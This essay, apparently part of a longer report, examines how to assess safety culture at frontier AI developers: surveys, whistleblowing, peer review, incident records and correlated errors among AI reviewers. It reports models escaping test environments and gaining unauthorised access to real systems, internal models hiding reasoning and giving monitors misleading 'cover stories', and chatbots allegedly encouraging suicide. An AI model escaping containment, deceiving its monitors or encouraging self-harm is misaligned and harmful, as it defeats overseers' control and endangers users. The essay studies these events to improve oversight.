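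Every question in AIWI's survey is optional, including which company the person works for, and AIWI doesn't compare companies. This protects respondents but makes it hard to calculate a response rate for each company or find a department that disagrees with the rest. Employees who trust a whistleblowing charity enough to respond may also be unusually worried. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors, which might deter cautious engineers from responding.

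Employees have several reasons not to disclose problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) mentions confidentiality agreements, the risk that admitting a known problem will make the company liable, and research finding that groups behave more dishonestly when everyone shares the reward. At an AI developer, that reward could be a successful launch or a higher company valuation. The paper suggests protecting whistleblowers and paying bonuses for compliance. Protecting whistleblowers seems safer, because a bonus for having no breaches also rewards people for not reporting them.

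The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study which found that engineers knew and cared about the risks, but that raising concerns harmed them professionally. If the same is true at the leading developers, an anonymous survey could reveal a lot. The companies would have to let an outsider send the same questionnaire to everyone and report the results by team. Nuclear plants typically repeat such surveys every two or three years, but AI developers would have to do so more often because their models and staff change much faster.

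Testimony from former employees is already plentiful. In February 2026, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within the same week. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

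An assessor can't check an accusation that general. Asking Coxon about the last three times he saw someone cut a safety test short would be more useful, but confidentiality terms might prevent him from answering. Speaking freely has also carried a financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and AIWI says he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

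Companies could release former employees from confidentiality obligations for interviews with an independent assessor. The assessor should talk to everyone who left in the past year, including those who were content, because people who resign in public are not typical of those who leave.

### Peer review between competitors

INPO's reviews work partly because an accident at one nuclear plant threatens every operator. Kroll and colleagues write that nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safe practices, and that this recognition is uneven at best in AI. Developers are also racing one another, so a Google engineer visiting Anthropic could learn a lot that Anthropic would not want Google to know.

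A narrower review would be easier to arrange because it would reveal much less about a company's next model than a tour of the training team would. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Reviewers from each company could examine how the other handled its incident: who noticed first, whom they told, and whether anyone had raised the possibility beforehand.

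Peers would still share many of the industry's assumptions, especially if people often change employers as Coxon did. Including an accident investigator from aviation would help.

### Too few companies to compare

The Future of Life Institute already provides a comparison group. In July 2026 it published grades for nine AI companies on 37 indicators, with overall grades ranging from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. One indicator covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns. But only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, and it acknowledges that relying on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. It also can't independently verify what companies tell it.

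Even with excellent surveys at all nine companies, researchers could hardly test whether the scores predicted anything, because with so few companies a correlation between scores and incidents would have to reach about 0.67 to pass the usual significance test. The American nuclear study covered 63 sites, so a correlation there had to reach only about 0.25, and most of those it found were below 0.4.

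A developer could get more comparisons by surveying its own teams separately, as the Baker Panel did with BP's refineries. If security staff think managers rush releases but product staff don't think so, the company can investigate why their views differ.

### Writing a norm without an accident record

The nuclear industry developed its safety norms after accidents had shown what could go wrong. AI developers have no comparable history, but the industry's norms about how people treat warnings should still carry over fairly well, because suppressing bad news is dangerous in any industry. Its norms about how much risk to accept are much harder to borrow.

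Kroll and colleagues give an example from banking that would make a useful norm. Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed it was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in the model behind the test. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. An assessor could check whether anyone at an AI developer has similarly changed the pass mark after a model failed a safety test.

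AI companies' public safety commitments have shifted in a somewhat similar way. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies may have good reasons, since a pause by one of them could achieve little if the others carry on. But an assessor who compares each company only with its latest policy will miss the change, as NASA's reviewers did with the O-rings.

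Technology companies already know how to set a limit in advance. In site reliability engineering, a practice for keeping online services running, managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds it, new features have to wait. Leaders can often override the rule, but must then go through a formal review. Kroll and colleagues say this works because leaders commit beforehand to valuing reliability over short-term pressure to launch. An AI developer could do the same for safety by deciding in advance how many unexplained test failures will delay a release.

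### What a falling incident count means

Incident records look like the most promising method for AI developers because so much of their work leaves a digital trace. But Kroll and colleagues point out that software tools automatically record changes to the code, while people record the reasons for decisions haphazardly, if at all. An assessor may be able to find out exactly when someone switched off a monitor, but not who agreed to it or why. Companies would need to record every exception to a safety rule, with the name of the person who approved it and an expiry date.

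Incident counts are also harder to interpret when models conceal things. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading "cover story". A fall in recorded incidents may therefore mean that the models are behaving better or that the monitors are catching less.

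A company can partly separate these explanations by staging violations and counting how many the monitors catch. In an invented example, the monitors record 40 real incidents in March and 30 in June. They catch 40 of 50 staged violations in March but only 25 of 50 in June. If they catch real incidents at the same rates, there were about 40/0.8 = 50 real incidents in March and 30/0.5 = 60 in June, so incidents rose while the recorded number fell. The staged violations can include only tricks that somebody has thought of, so the June estimate may still be too low.

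### Do the reviewers come from the same circles?

Public documents support part of the claim that AI developers' staff, evaluators and funders all belong to one small community.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, co-wrote *Affirmative safety* and is one of the seven experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. He was also a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Scholefield and colleagues thank him in their treaty proposal for his insights. Robert Trager, another of the graders, led one of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review. Simeon Campos, another co-author of *Affirmative safety*, works at SaferAI. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks, and SaferAI helped G42 write one. AIWI supported the Future of Life Institute's research on whistleblowing policies.

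Most of these links are among the companies' critics. METR acknowledges social ties to company staff, which is evidence of a link between evaluators and developers. The evidence about funders is weaker. Kroll and colleagues write that organised concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They cite other researchers for this but don't trace who funds whom.

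These connections don't seem to have made the graders lenient, since no company got better than a C+. The greater danger is that people who read the same papers will leave out the same topics. The institute tries to reduce this risk by choosing graders from several countries and disciplines, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds affect their judgements. But all seven graders work on AI, so the panel lacks a career accident investigator from another industry.

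### Two opposite mistakes

Coxon and many of the employees in Mills's report think developers accept far too much risk. The companies' own estimates support this view. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 percent. They suggest, as an illustration, that a developer should have to keep the risk of humans losing control of AI below 1 in 100,000, which is one ten-thousandth of Amodei's lower figure.

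The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Amodei's estimate was for AI in general and the limit would apply to one developer. But a company that proposed a nuclear reactor with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would not get a licence. People who hear such estimates at work every week may stop finding them shocking.

Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, worry instead that concern about hypothetical future AI draws attention away from harm that existing systems cause. They describe software that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used past spending to measure how ill patients were, but less had been spent on Black patients for the same conditions, so it underestimated how ill they were. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but didn't see that their measure was biased.

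That is a good example of a blind spot, but it concerns healthcare software, and Kroll and colleagues don't measure how the leading AI developers divide their attention. The summer's escapes also make loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical. But a company could prepare carefully for an escape and still neglect users in distress. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged people who later killed themselves.

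Both criticisms could be right, because staff can overestimate one danger and underestimate another. A survey with only a general question about whether "safety" gets enough attention would not separate these two errors. An assessor should ask about each danger separately and compare the answers with the judgement of people who know that danger from other work, such as psychiatrists for distressed users and security specialists for escapes.

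### Is the blind spot actually shared?

Many people inside these companies see a risk of losing control of AI. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees published in July 2026, warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

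When Coxon resigned, important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that within days the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown too.

Mills's report for Axios in November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic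 said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model.

None of this shows what share of staff are worried. The signatories are a small fraction of the people who work at these companies, and worried employees are more likely to sign a statement or talk to a reporter. Each company could find out by asking its staff anonymously whether they think its strongest internal model is safe to release.

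Even so, a danger that a chief scientist warns about in public is not a shared blind spot. It looks more like a known danger that went unheeded, such as the general condition of the Texas City refinery. The companies might answer that they have heeded the warnings but can't slow down alone, and *Pacing the Frontier* makes a similar point about competitive pressure.

At Texas City, however, people who feared a catastrophe had overlooked the tower that caused it. Employees who are worried and employees who are confident at an AI developer may likewise share a more specific assumption. Both groups might, for example, focus on what the model can do and pay little attention to duller matters, such as which contractor can reach the test computers or who is on duty overnight. This is only a guess, and public dissent can't settle it, because employees don't resign over dangers they haven't noticed.

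### AI models as a second opinion

A developer could also ask AI models to review its incident reports and interview notes. A model can read every document and has no career to protect. But even a model from another company, which might seem like an outside reviewer, will help with a shared blind spot only if it makes different mistakes from the developer's staff.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

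Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel of nine AI judges all came from different companies. The best models probably learn from much of the same text, using similar methods.

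Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers (about 9 percent) were wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking them to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth about twice as many independent votes as the panel of models.

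Extra copies of the same model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Software has a similar problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve different models tended to fail the same tests. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

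All these studies used tasks such as answering questions, forecasting or writing code, and none had models judge an organisation. Kohli's panel also included models that are now well behind the best. But if more capable models make more similar mistakes, a developer can't assume newer models are more independent.

Kim and colleagues found that AI models used to judge other models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. The judges also underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. A developer that uses an older, trusted model to check a newer, more accurate one could underrate the newer model in the same way.

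Disagreement between models is more useful. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. So on about one question in seven, some model had the right answer and the others outvoted it, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Anyone using several models to assess a safety culture should therefore have a person read the minority opinions instead of counting votes.

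Models are probably best at searching for things that a person can then check. A model could list every safety exception that managers have renewed more than twice, or every risk that a company describes more calmly in public than in private. The developer could first test the model on records from the months before the summer's escapes, to see whether it picks out the weaknesses that mattered. The test would need a model trained before the escapes, because a newer one's training data might include accounts of what happened.
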